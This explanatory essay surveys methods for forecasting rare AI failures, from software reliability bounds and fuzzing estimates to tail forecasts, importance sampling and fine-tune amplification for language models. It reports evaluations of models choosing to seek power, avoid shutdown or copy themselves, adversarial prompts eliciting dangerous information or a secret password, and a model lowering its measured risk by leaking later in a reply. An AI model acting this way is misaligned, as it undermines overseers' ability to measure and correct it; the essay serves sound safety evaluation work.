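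In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) compared the bound with field data from an operating system made by the computer company Stratus. They also derived a tighter bound by assuming that the logarithms of the faults' failure rates follow a bell curve. They expected this pattern because a fault deep inside a program causes a failure only if the program takes a particular series of branches, so the fault's failure rate is the product of many probabilities. The tighter bound is N/(√(2π) × σ × t), where σ is the spread of the curve.

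For the Stratus data, σ was 2.68, which makes the original bound about 2.5 times as high as the tighter one. The tighter bound should just touch the curve fitted to the data, so the original was at least 2.5 times as high as the curve throughout. The original bound held, but this was an easy test because the fitted curve, σ and the number of faults all came from the same failure records. Before release, a developer would have had to estimate the number of faults, perhaps from the number of lines of code, and an estimate half the true number would have halved the bound.

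### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

The Good–Turing estimate requires no guess about the number of faults. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it during the Second World War while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

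This works because any test in the record, had it come last, would have revealed something new only if no other test had the same result. The share of tests with one-off results is therefore the share that would have been surprises had they come last, and the next test should have about the same chance of being a surprise. For the same reason, counting the kinds of failure that occurred only once could distinguish the two imaginary car fleets.

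A hypothetical set of 10,000 chatbot tests produces 40 failures of eight kinds. One kind occurs 20 times, another eight, another five, two occur twice each, and three occur once each.

- The overall failure rate is 40 in 10,000.
- The Good–Turing estimate for new kinds of failure is 3 in 10,000.

At a billion messages a day, kinds of failure that never appeared in testing would together cause about 300,000 failures a day. Fixing all eight known kinds would not prevent these failures. The estimate is rough because it depends on only three one-off failures, and it doesn't identify the unseen kinds.

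If every test passes, there are no one-off failures to count, and the estimate is zero. *STADS* (2018), by the software-testing researcher Marcel Böhme, avoids this problem by counting parts of the program's code instead of failures. Böhme applied the method to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any crash it. If every input that triggers a new bug also reaches new code, the chance of reaching new code is an upper bound on the chance of finding a new bug. In one example, this upper bound fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours of fuzzing to 0.8 in a million after a day.

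A line of code that has run correctly thousands of times can still fail on a rare value, as the Pentium's division instruction did.

In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) checked such forecasts on eight widely used programs. They fuzzed each program, made a forecast, then ran the same number of inputs again and counted how many reached new code. The usual estimate was often far too high because one unusual input can reach hundreds of new pieces of code, and the method counts each piece separately. They corrected this by counting the inputs that reached any code no other input had reached. The table shows results from one fuzzing run each on Freetype2, which draws fonts, and Libpng, which reads images.

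| Program and fuzzing time | Usual forecast | Corrected forecast | Later runs that reached new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freetype2, 1 hour | 200 | 57 | 61 |
| Freetype2, 24 hours | 425 | 59 | 58 |
| Libpng, 1 hour | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Libpng, 6 hours | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Libpng, 24 hours | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The corrected forecasts for Freetype2 are very accurate. Those for Libpng are less reliable because so few runs were still finding anything new. Across the eight programs, the correction reduced the typical error to about a fifth. On average, the chance of reaching new code in Freetype2 fell to 1 in 10,000 after 93 minutes of fuzzing. The corrected estimate reached that level after 92 minutes and the usual estimate after almost six hours, so a tester who planned to stop at that level would have saved hours by using the corrected one.

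Forecasts of new code were much less accurate when used to forecast bugs. In four programs with bugs that fuzzing could find within a day, even the corrected estimate overstated the chance of finding a new bug by average factors of about 40 to 350. The estimate is an upper bound and most new code contains no bug, so an overestimate is expected. A developer who used it to predict the number of failures would expect far too many.

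### Tests that learn where to look

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every test comes from the same distribution. Many fuzzers break this assumption by design. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and generates variations of it, so later inputs are more likely to reach nearby code. The chance of finding a particular bug can therefore rise during testing, and an estimate based on earlier inputs will then be too low.

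*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimates substantially understate the risk for greybox fuzzers. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need to test for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low. The paper proposes new estimates that account for how the inputs change during testing.

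These methods are still inaccurate. Lee and Böhme tested two of them on the same eight programs. One uses only the results since the fuzzer last found a promising input, and its estimates were more than 100 times too low for every program. The other combines separate estimates for each input the fuzzer is varying. Its estimates were typically about 70 times too high, which Lee and Böhme's correction reduced to about 33. Overestimating wastes testing time, but an estimate 100 times too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous program. People who test a chatbot by following up on prompts that nearly worked create the same problem, because their later prompts are more likely to succeed than their earlier ones.

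### When the inputs change

All these results apply only to the mix of inputs in the tests. A fuzzer's inputs are often malformed files that few users would ever open, so a one-in-a-million chance that the next fuzzer input reaches new code doesn't mean the next user's input has the same chance.

If developers know how the mix will change, they may be able to adjust the result. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) recalculates the N/(e × t) bound from the change in how often each segment of the program runs. Suppose one fault lies in the code that handles the chatbot's very long conversations. After a million test messages, the bound for that fault is about 370 failures in a billion messages. If very long conversations are 100 times as common in real use as in the tests, the bound rises to about 37,000. If the tests contained no very long conversations,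 they set no limit on how many failures the fault could cause.

Developers can also prepare for a change they can't predict. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, Bishop (2013) said that tests designed to exercise all parts of the code fairly could make the result much less sensitive to such a change. This works for programs that handle different inputs with different code. A language model performs almost the same calculations for every prompt, so its developer can't tell from the code which kinds of prompt the tests have missed.

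## Forecasting from the riskiest test prompts

A test usually records only whether the model's answer was acceptable. Developers of language models can learn more from each test, because the model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Two prompts may pass even though one had a 1-in-100 chance of producing a bad answer and the other 1 in a trillion. Jones and colleagues, at Anthropic, forecast what will happen when the model receives many more prompts by using the test prompts that were most likely to produce a bad answer.

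### From ten scores to a forecast

The method starts with each test prompt's elicitation probability, p. For one exact output, the developer can calculate p without generating any answers, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of that output. For a broader kind of failure, the developer has to estimate p by sampling many answers to each prompt and counting the bad ones.

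The developer then converts each p to a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a riskier prompt. The conversion spreads out tiny probabilities that would all look like zero on an ordinary scale.

Next, the developer ranks the scores. Among 999 test prompts, the highest score counts as one that 1 prompt in 1,000 reaches, the second highest as one that 2 in 1,000 reach, and so on. Calling this frequency S, the developer fits a straight line through the ten highest scores:

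log S = aψ + b

The slope, a, is negative because higher scores are rarer. If the model will receive n prompts after release, the riskiest should have roughly the score that 1 prompt in n reaches. Setting S to 1/n gives −log n = aψ + b, and therefore:

ψ = −(log n + b) / a

Converting the score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) gives the forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), an outside analysis of the method, uses the same formula. The original paper prints b with a different sign, which doesn't follow from its equation for the line.

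Suppose the 1-in-100 test prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.000001 and the 1-in-1,000 prompt has one of 0.0001. A line through just these two points has a slope of about −5.68 and an intercept, b, of about −19.5.

| How rare the prompt is | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.002 (forecast) |
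| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 0.017 (forecast) |
| 1 in a billion | 0.21 | 0.45 (forecast) |

Writing the probabilities as powers of ten makes the forecasts easy to check. The measured probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so a tenfold increase in rarity moved the exponent a third of the way to zero. Repeating that step gives 10^−2.67, or about 0.002, and then 10^−1.78, or about 0.017. The exponent never reaches zero, so the forecast probability rises quickly at first, then levels off without exceeding 1.

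### Why the scores might follow a straight line

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the highest or lowest of many observations. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reviews its central theorem, which concerns the highest of many independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution of that highest value, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges as the number of draws grows, the limit must be of the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull type.

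Jones and colleagues assume that the highest score follows a Gumbel distribution. The chance that it exceeds x is then:

1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β))

Here μ sets the distribution's position and β its spread. When x is large, the inner exponential is tiny, and the whole expression is almost equal to e^(−(x−μ)/β). The logarithm of this approximation is −x/β + μ/β, which is a straight line in x. For a single prompt, the logarithm of the probability is also nearly a straight line, with the same slope. This is because, when a score is very rare, the chance that at least one of 1,000 prompts reaches it is about 1,000 times the chance that one prompt does, so the two logarithms differ by about log 1,000 whatever the value of x.

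The theorem doesn't determine which of the three types applies. Jones and colleagues argue for Gumbel by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. For one target output, that error is −log p. Trying more prompts and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for the riskiest prompt might fall in the same way.

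This makes a straight line plausible but doesn't guarantee one. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the line bends for several common distributions, including the bell curve, even though the highest of many draws from a bell curve approaches a Gumbel distribution. The developer can check whether the top test scores lie on a line, but not whether the line stays straight beyond them.

### Three forecasts from one line

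Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities.

- Worst-prompt risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts that the model receives after release.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n prompts once.

The table above gives the first quantity. To get the second, the developer puts the threshold's score into the equation for the line. In the example, about 1 prompt in 51,000 would have an elicitation probability above 1 percent, and about 1 in 2.4 billion would have a probability above 50 percent.

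The third depends on all the risky prompts together. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts has a 1.7 percent chance of producing a failure, the next riskiest about 1 percent, the one after that 0.7 percent, and so on. If the prompts all lie on the line, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 percent. A developer who looked only at the worst prompt would underestimate this chance by a factor of about six.

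### Forecasts of dangerous answers

The first experiment used 19 short pieces of dangerous information, nine about biological weapons or pathogens and ten about chemical weapons, explosives or drugs. For each one, a model trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the information. Jones and colleagues removed prompts that already contained one of the answer's key words. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to make forecasts, which they compared with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

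They also tried a log-normal method, which assumes a different shape for the tail. The table gives each method's average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Line through the top ten | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts of worst-prompt risk missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Large misses account for much of this average, since 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten and the other 28 percent must have missed by an average factor of at least 2,500. Some of these misses may not matter, because the paper plots probabilities down to 10⁻⁴⁰, and a developer has no reason to care whether a prompt's risk is 10⁻³⁰ or 10⁻³³. In their summary for Anthropic, Jones and colleagues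 report that 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but they don't specify which forecasts this covers.

More encouragingly, the line underestimated the worst-prompt risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method.

More test prompts also reduced the average error in worst-prompt risk, from 2.0 powers of ten with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. The log-normal method hardly improved. Jones and colleagues suggest that a larger test set is more likely to reach the extreme tail, where the line should be straight. The ten highest of 100 scores are the top tenth, which may include fairly ordinary prompts.

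In their largest test of aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues reached 500,000 prompts by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000. The test therefore checked the arithmetic for a larger number of uses, but not whether new prompts would be riskier.

### Exact sentences and correct answers

Most of these results concern the chance that the model produces one exact sentence. The same instructions with two ingredients in a different order count as a different output, so the measured probability can be far below the chance of a dangerous answer.

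Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing a key word, such as the name of an essential ingredient. Their forecasts of the worst prompt's risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the riskiest test prompt would remain the riskiest in the larger set gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3. When the highest probability was below 50 percent in the tests but above 50 percent in the larger set, the forecast correctly exceeded 50 percent three-quarters of the time.

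This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but a key word is a crude sign of danger, because an answer that warns the user never to handle an ingredient also contains its name. The forecasts extended only to 10,000 prompts, because sampling answers takes much more compute than calculating the probability of one sentence.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) developed a method that takes less compute to estimate a prompt's risk, which is how often a model answers it harmfully, as judged by another model. They used these estimates to predict the risk of the worst prompt in a larger set. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a risk above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

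The researchers' predictions were reliable at several thresholds, but the test was fairly easy. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests and randomly put 30 percent of these 7,725 prompts in the test set. The remaining set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and most requests would have had rewordings in both.

Wording matters for any forecast based on a list of prompts, as it did for Kelly and colleagues' easy questions. The model Phi-4 had about a 1-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19 percent chance for one rewording of the question.

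### Forecasts of unwanted actions

The second experiment tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that set up a model for a job such as sales or medical advice. With each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions from a set of 107. The elicitation probability was the chance that it picked the unwanted option.

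The forecasts of worst-prompt risk were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. These averages include questions on which some test prompt had already made the unwanted option the more likely one, so the developer would have known about the problem without a forecast. On the other questions, the forecasts were off by 14 points and the log-normal method by 18, a much smaller advantage. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, neither method was clearly better.

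The line did much better than the log-normal method at forecasting how many system prompts would make the unwanted option the more likely one when none in the test set had. Its forecasts were off by an average factor of about 11, while the log-normal method's were off by a factor of more than 10,000.

Some of the choices are hard to call misaligned. In one question, a government agency lets the model either analyse data for existing policies or help create new ones, and helping create new ones counts as seeking power. Jones and colleagues also caution that a model's multiple-choice answers might differ from what it does when it can respond freely.

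### How much depends on ten prompts

With 1,000 test prompts, the ten riskiest determine the line, and the other 990 are used only to establish how rare those ten are. The forecast can therefore change considerably depending on which high-risk prompts happen to be in the sample.

Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the effect of luck when the true line is perfectly straight. With 44 test prompts and 891 later ones, luck typically causes an error as large as the error from misjudging the number of later prompts by a factor of 25. In the worked example, an error of that size would change the forecast from 0.017 to about 0.1 or 0.0007.

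They also found that the method tends to forecast too high. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 score, but on average that score is about 1.8 times as rare. This error and the way the method fits the line make the forecast rise too fast. If the later set is 100 times as large as the test set, the average forecast is the right one for a set 460 times as large. Jones and colleagues had noticed that their forecasts were slightly too high, and that the excess grew as they forecast further ahead.

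An earlier version of Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* calls overestimation the safety-favourable direction. The later version warns against treating it as a safety margin, because the size of the overestimate depends on the number of prompts and the shape of the tail. A developer can remove the average excess by adjusting the assumed rarity of each score, then add a deliberate margin, though luck will still affect the forecast.

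The danger grows as the forecast extends further beyond the tests. Jones and colleagues forecast from at most 1,000 prompts to at most 90,000, and they acknowledge that a test set could itself have been that large. They believe that reaching billions would need only slightly more extrapolation on their graph. But equal distances on the graph represent equal multiples, so going from 1,000 to a billion is about three times as far as going from 1,000 to 90,000.

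A small change to the worked example shows how much this can matter. If the 1-in-1,000 prompt had an elicitation probability of 0.00005 instead of 0.0001, the forecast at 1 in 100,000 would fall from 0.017 to 0.006, a factor of less than three. But prompts with more than a 50 percent chance of failure would become 40 times as rare, falling from 1 in 2.4 billion to 1 in 97 billion. At a billion prompts a day, the developer would expect one such prompt about every three months instead of every two or three days.

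### Prompts unlike the tests

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same collection, so the two sets differed only in size. Real users may send different kinds of prompts, and some will change their prompts in response to the model's refusals. Jones and colleagues suggest taking realistic test prompts from past conversations or a small trial.

Even a random sample of real prompts can miss a rare, risky kind. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 is in an obscure dialect, and the model has a 50 percent chance of failing on each of these. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of containing none of them, while a set of 100,000 would contain about ten. If the other prompts follow the line in the worked example, the forecast failure probability for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is 0.017, but the true probability is 0.5.

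Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately produced this kind of error with a model that was supposed to keep a password secret. They took all the test prompts from the mildest family of attacks and the later prompts from stronger families. The forecasts of the worst leak were too low in 67 of 70 cases.

They also tested the method on 85,601 real messages to ChatGPT that the compilers of a public collection had marked as toxic. For 11 freely available models, they calculated the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast was too low for every model at at least one deployment size. The largest underestimate for each model ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246, and forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

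These factors exaggerate the usual error because they come from the size at which each model's forecasts were least accurate. The tests were also less than half as large as the smallest ones that Jones and colleagues used. Schwarzer and Niekum separately analyzed one small model, using a similar collection and the same kind of score, and always forecast for a set ten times as large as the test set. Their average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't assume that forecasts will always err on the safe side by being too high, or that more tests will steadily reduce the errors.

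Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the line may reflect the mix of prompts in a collection more than the range of answers a model gives in one situation. One of Jones and colleagues' experiments supports this. They had two models write prompts to draw out the same dangerous sentences and used the method to predict which model would find the riskier prompt for the same cost. In one example, the risk rose faster with prompts from the more expensive model, but the cheaper one was still the better choice because it could write ten times as many. The forecasts picked the right model 79 percent of the time when the choice made a difference of more than a hundredfold, and 63 percent of the time overall. Always picking the model that was more often the right choice would have been right 54 percent of the time overall.

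A forecast for one source of prompts may therefore be wrong for another, even for the same model. None of these experiments compared a forecast with the traffic of a newly released model. OpenAI has made that comparison by replaying past conversations.

### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its risks follow the line more closely. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to make a forecast for the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. To stop the model from becoming more predictable by becoming more dangerous, they block adjustments that would directly raise a prompt's risk.

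In the password experiment, this reduced the forecast's average squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not seen in training. It also made leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, the first attempts ruined the models, which then replied mostly with strings of asterisks. A gentler version left a small model's ordinary answers almost unchanged. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts, reducing the squared error by a factor of about three.

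The training needs a large set of prompts that includes the rare, risky kinds, so it can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody has collected. A model could also learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, in a part the score doesn't cover. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in longer replies from a larger model. The model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies before training and in none after.

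## Making failures frequent in tests and correcting for it

Sampling answers is a slow way to estimate a small elicitation probability. If a model fails on a prompt once in 100,000 answers, it takes about a million answers to see ten failures, and someone has to judge every answer. Importance sampling needs far fewer answers. The developer changes the model or its surroundings to make failures common, then corrects the estimate for how much the change raised their probability.

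### Weighting each failure

Let p(y) be the probability that the real model gives the answer y, and q(y) the probability that the altered model gives it. The developer draws k answers from the altered model and estimates the failure rate as:

(1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

Here h is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. A bad answer that the altered model gives 10,000 times as often as the real one counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average because the altered model gives each answer y with probability q(y), and multiplying that by the answer's weight, p(y)/q(y), gives p(y), its probability under the real model.

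Suppose the chatbot fails on one prompt with a probability of 0.00001, always with the same bad answer, and an altered version gives that answer with a probability of 0.1. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001. About 100 of 1,000 answers from the altered version fail, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 0.00001. The estimate is typically off by about 10 percent because of chance. The developer would need about 11 million answers from the real model to get an equally precise estimate.

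The method underestimates the failure rate if the altered version never fails in one of the ways the real model does. Suppose the chatbot has two bad answers, A with a probability of 0.000004 and B with a probability of 0.000006, and the altered version produces only A. The estimate will be 0.000004, which is 60 percent too low. A larger sample makes this wrong estimate more precise, and developers can't tell from the sample that B is missing.

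If the altered version gives B once in a million answers, the formula is right on average but of little use. Each B has a weight of 6, and a sample of 1,000 answers has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing one. That single B would raise the estimate to about 0.006, 600 times the true rate. Nearly all the other samples give 0.000004.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Self-driving cars crash too rarely for ordinary driving to measure their crash rate quickly, so engineers have used importance sampling to test them. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated vehicles around a self-driving car to create dangerous situations. These vehicles usually drove as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one might cut in or brake, with a probability that a neural network had learned.

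Each manoeuvre has a ratio, which is the probability that real drivers would make it divided by the probability that the trained vehicle does. If drivers cut in at a given moment once in 1,000 times and the trained vehicle does so half the time, the ratio is 0.002. The weight of a crash is the product of the ratios for the whole drive. The training penalised crashes with large weights because a few of them make the estimate unstable. It also skipped uneventful moments, which made up 99.78 percent of the time steps in the basic highway test.

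In that test, the car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic and once in 310 drives in the trained traffic. To estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent, Feng and colleagues needed 190 million drives in ordinary traffic but an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

The researchers also ran 234 million ordinary drives to check the method. The weighted results matched the ordinary ones in overall crash rate, crash types and impact speeds, within the limited precision of the comparison. At the ordinary crash rate, 234 million drives produce only about 37 crashes, which the researchers divided among four types. With so few crashes, the check would have exposed a large error in the overall rate but could have missed a substantial error in the rate of one uncommon type.

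A high crash rate in the tests is little evidence that the estimated crash rate is accurate. One version of the training, which learned from the traffic it was producing, caused more and more crashes as it went on, yet its weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. This would be expected if it had concentrated on some ways of crashing and neglected others.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks, feeding it simulated traffic so that it reacted to vehicles that weren't there. They reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. They estimated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million drives on each.

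These results apply only to the traffic in the simulator. The researchers varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but not, for example, the weather. Weighting can't account for a kind of crash that the simulator's ordinary traffic can't produce, such as the one in which another car threw a pedestrian into the path of Cruise's robotaxi.

### From single words to whole answers

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the research group ARC studied this problem in language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs* (2024). They used small models that always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so only the input was random. They picked tokens that a model would output between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, then gave each estimation method enough computing power for about 65,000 inputs. Counting how often a token appears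 in that many inputs nearly always gives zero.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. They changed the random inputs to favour words that made the target token more likely, then weighted the results to correct for the change. Another method fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculated how often that activity would be extreme enough to produce the target, without searching for actual failures.

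Importance sampling did better in ARC's comparison, but it depends on finding inputs that cause failures. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from the input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces one particular code, but its probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. The experiment was also far from real use, because the inputs were strings of unrelated tokens and the failure was a single unwanted token, which a developer could block with a filter.

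Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and let the answer vary, as it does in a real chatbot. To steer the model, they average its internal activity separately over safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of the difference between the two averages to its activity while it writes. Larger multiples make the model answer harmfully more often.

Stronger steering can make the estimate less reliable. An answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences compound. If the steered model makes each token of a 100-token answer 5 percent more likely, the answer's weight is about 1/130. When weights vary this much, a few answers can dominate the estimate.

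Angell and colleagues therefore keep the steered model close to the original. They blend the two models' token probabilities, which also ensures that the blended model can produce every answer the original can. They may also switch back to the original partway through an answer, after which every ratio is exactly 1. They use a trial run on a tenth of the prompts to choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point.

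In a test on 313 harmful requests, the method's estimates from 1,000 answers per request generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000. The researchers report that 500 answers are enough to estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a direct sample of 500 answers would contain no failures 95 percent of the time.

The direct counts also show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that sometimes get a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer, but to 74 percent at least once when it answered each request 10,000 times.

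These counts can't confirm the smallest estimates. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 answers contains one failure on average, and the researchers left out requests with a direct count of zero. For one question, they estimate that the model Phi-4 answers harmfully five times in a trillion. Checking that directly would take hundreds of billions of answers.

Researchers can also reach rare answers without steering. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) looked for unusually hard-to-read stories from a model trained on children's stories. They repeatedly cut a story short, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result using a rule that favoured difficult text. They then combined samples made with the rule favouring difficult text to different degrees.

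### Reversing a fine-tune

Developers often make a failure rare by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on chosen examples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) measures how rare the failure has become by using the change that fine-tuning made to the model.

In the researchers' main example, the model Qwen3-8B completes a line of code that compares a secret token, similar to a password, with the correct one. An ordinary equality comparison can stop at the first wrong character, so an attacker who times it may learn how much of a guess was right. The researchers fine-tuned the model to use a function that avoids this leak. A test of 2,000 answers typically found no failures from either the original or the fine-tuned model, so it couldn't show whether the fine-tuning had helped. Measuring both failure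 rates directly took a few hundred thousand answers.

The first step, amplification, makes the failure common. For each possible next token u, the method compares the probability from the original model, M, with that from the fine-tuned model, N, and extends the difference:

log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α × (log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)) − log Z

The last term makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and 0 gives the original. Values above 0 shift the original model in the direction opposite to fine-tuning. If fine-tuning cut the odds of an unsafe token from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the odds rise to 1 in 100 at α = 1 and 1 in 10 at α = 2.

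The second step is to find a good value of α for the measurement. On a logarithmic scale, the failure rate in the example rises in nearly a straight line as α increases, then flattens because it can't exceed 100 percent. The developer wants many failures but has to choose an α on the straight part of the curve.

The developer can find that part without anyone judging the answers. For each of several values of α, the developer generates 128 answers and calculates how far the token probabilities have moved from the original model's. This distance grows as failures become common and levels off when nearly every answer fails. A formula converts the distances into a rough curve of the failure rate, and the developer chooses the upper end of the curve's last straight stretch, which was α = 4.5 in the example.

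Only the third step, estimation, requires labelling each answer as a failure or not. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, or about 12 percent. The developer also needs the line's slope to extend it back to the fine-tuned model. The token probabilities show how quickly each failing answer would become more likely if α rose slightly. Averaging this over the failures gives the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate at α = 4.5.

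Suppose the slope is 1.7. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units away, so its estimated failure rate is:

0.121 × e^(−1.7 × 5.5) ≈ 0.0000105

The fine-tuned model's estimated failure rate is about 1 in 95,000. The original model is 4.5 units away, which gives about 1 in 17,000. Small errors matter over such distances. A slope 10 percent lower would make the fine-tuned model's estimate about 2.5 times as high. A bend in the line beyond the measured point would add further error.

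The researchers also measured 41 of the estimated rates directly, and 37 of those estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. Each estimate used about 1,000 labelled answers, plus a few thousand unlabelled ones to find the measuring point. In a larger comparison of 49 rates, 1,024 direct samples per rate would have contained no failures for 30 of them.

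Pernice and Aranguri had earlier fitted a line through several labelled points along the same kind of path. With the same total number of labels, a line through four points was typically off by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.35 for the single point and its slope. The single point must be well placed, because when Reichherzer and colleagues moved it up by one unit of α, only 6 of 35 estimates remained within a factor of three.

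### Failures that amplification doesn't produce

Developers can also use the failing answers from the third step to compute an importance-sampling estimate, because they already know the model probabilities needed for the weights. Extrapolation is reliable only if the trend follows a straight line, while importance sampling depends on the amplified model producing the failures that matter.

Both worked well for short expressions, which usually have one obvious wrong version. Whole functions were harder, because a program can fail in many ways. The table shows five of the 12 results for functions. An estimate of 1 matches the direct count. The second column is the share of failing programs from the direct count that also appeared in the amplified tests.

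| Direct failure rate | Failing programs also seen in amplified tests | Extrapolation, relative to direct count | Weighting, relative to direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8,300 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 1 in 12,500 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 1 in 256 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 1 in 5,300 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the first row, weighting gave an estimate about 77 times too low because the amplified model hadn't written the programs that accounted for the real failure rate. In the second, a single rare failure with a large weight pushed the estimate too high. These are the two errors from the example of answers A and B. A developer wouldn't have the second column before release, since it requires the direct count that the method is meant to replace.

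Extrapolation did much better in the first two rows, but it's hard to say why, because none of the failing programs in the direct count had appeared in the tests used for the extrapolation. The second and third rows come from the same task, one training step apart, but the second estimate was within 14 percent and the third was about eight times too low. All the direct failures in these two rows were also debatable. The programs used a safe function to read a file but didn't catch the error it raised on a malicious file, so they failed the benchmark's security test without doing anything shown to be unsafe.

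The 41 results include only rates for which the direct count contained at least five failures. A stricter rule for choosing the measuring point gave no estimate for 5 of 35 rates, but the other 30 estimates were all within a factor of three. All the evidence comes from one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

### Copying the most dangerous beginnings

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from molecular simulation and applies it without altering the model. The model begins many answers at once and pauses at intervals. At each pause, the method copies the partial answers that seem to be heading for failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts how much each remaining answer counts in the estimate to compensate.

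Suppose the model has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look dangerous. The method fills 50 places with copies of those two and 50 places from the other 98, which look harmless. The 50 harmless beginnings share a weight of 0.98, and the 50 dangerous copies share 0.02, or 0.0004 each. The model continues all 100 separately. If five of the dangerous copies end in failure and no harmless one does, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.002. Without copying, the two dangerous beginnings, each with a 10 percent chance of failure, would usually produce no failures.

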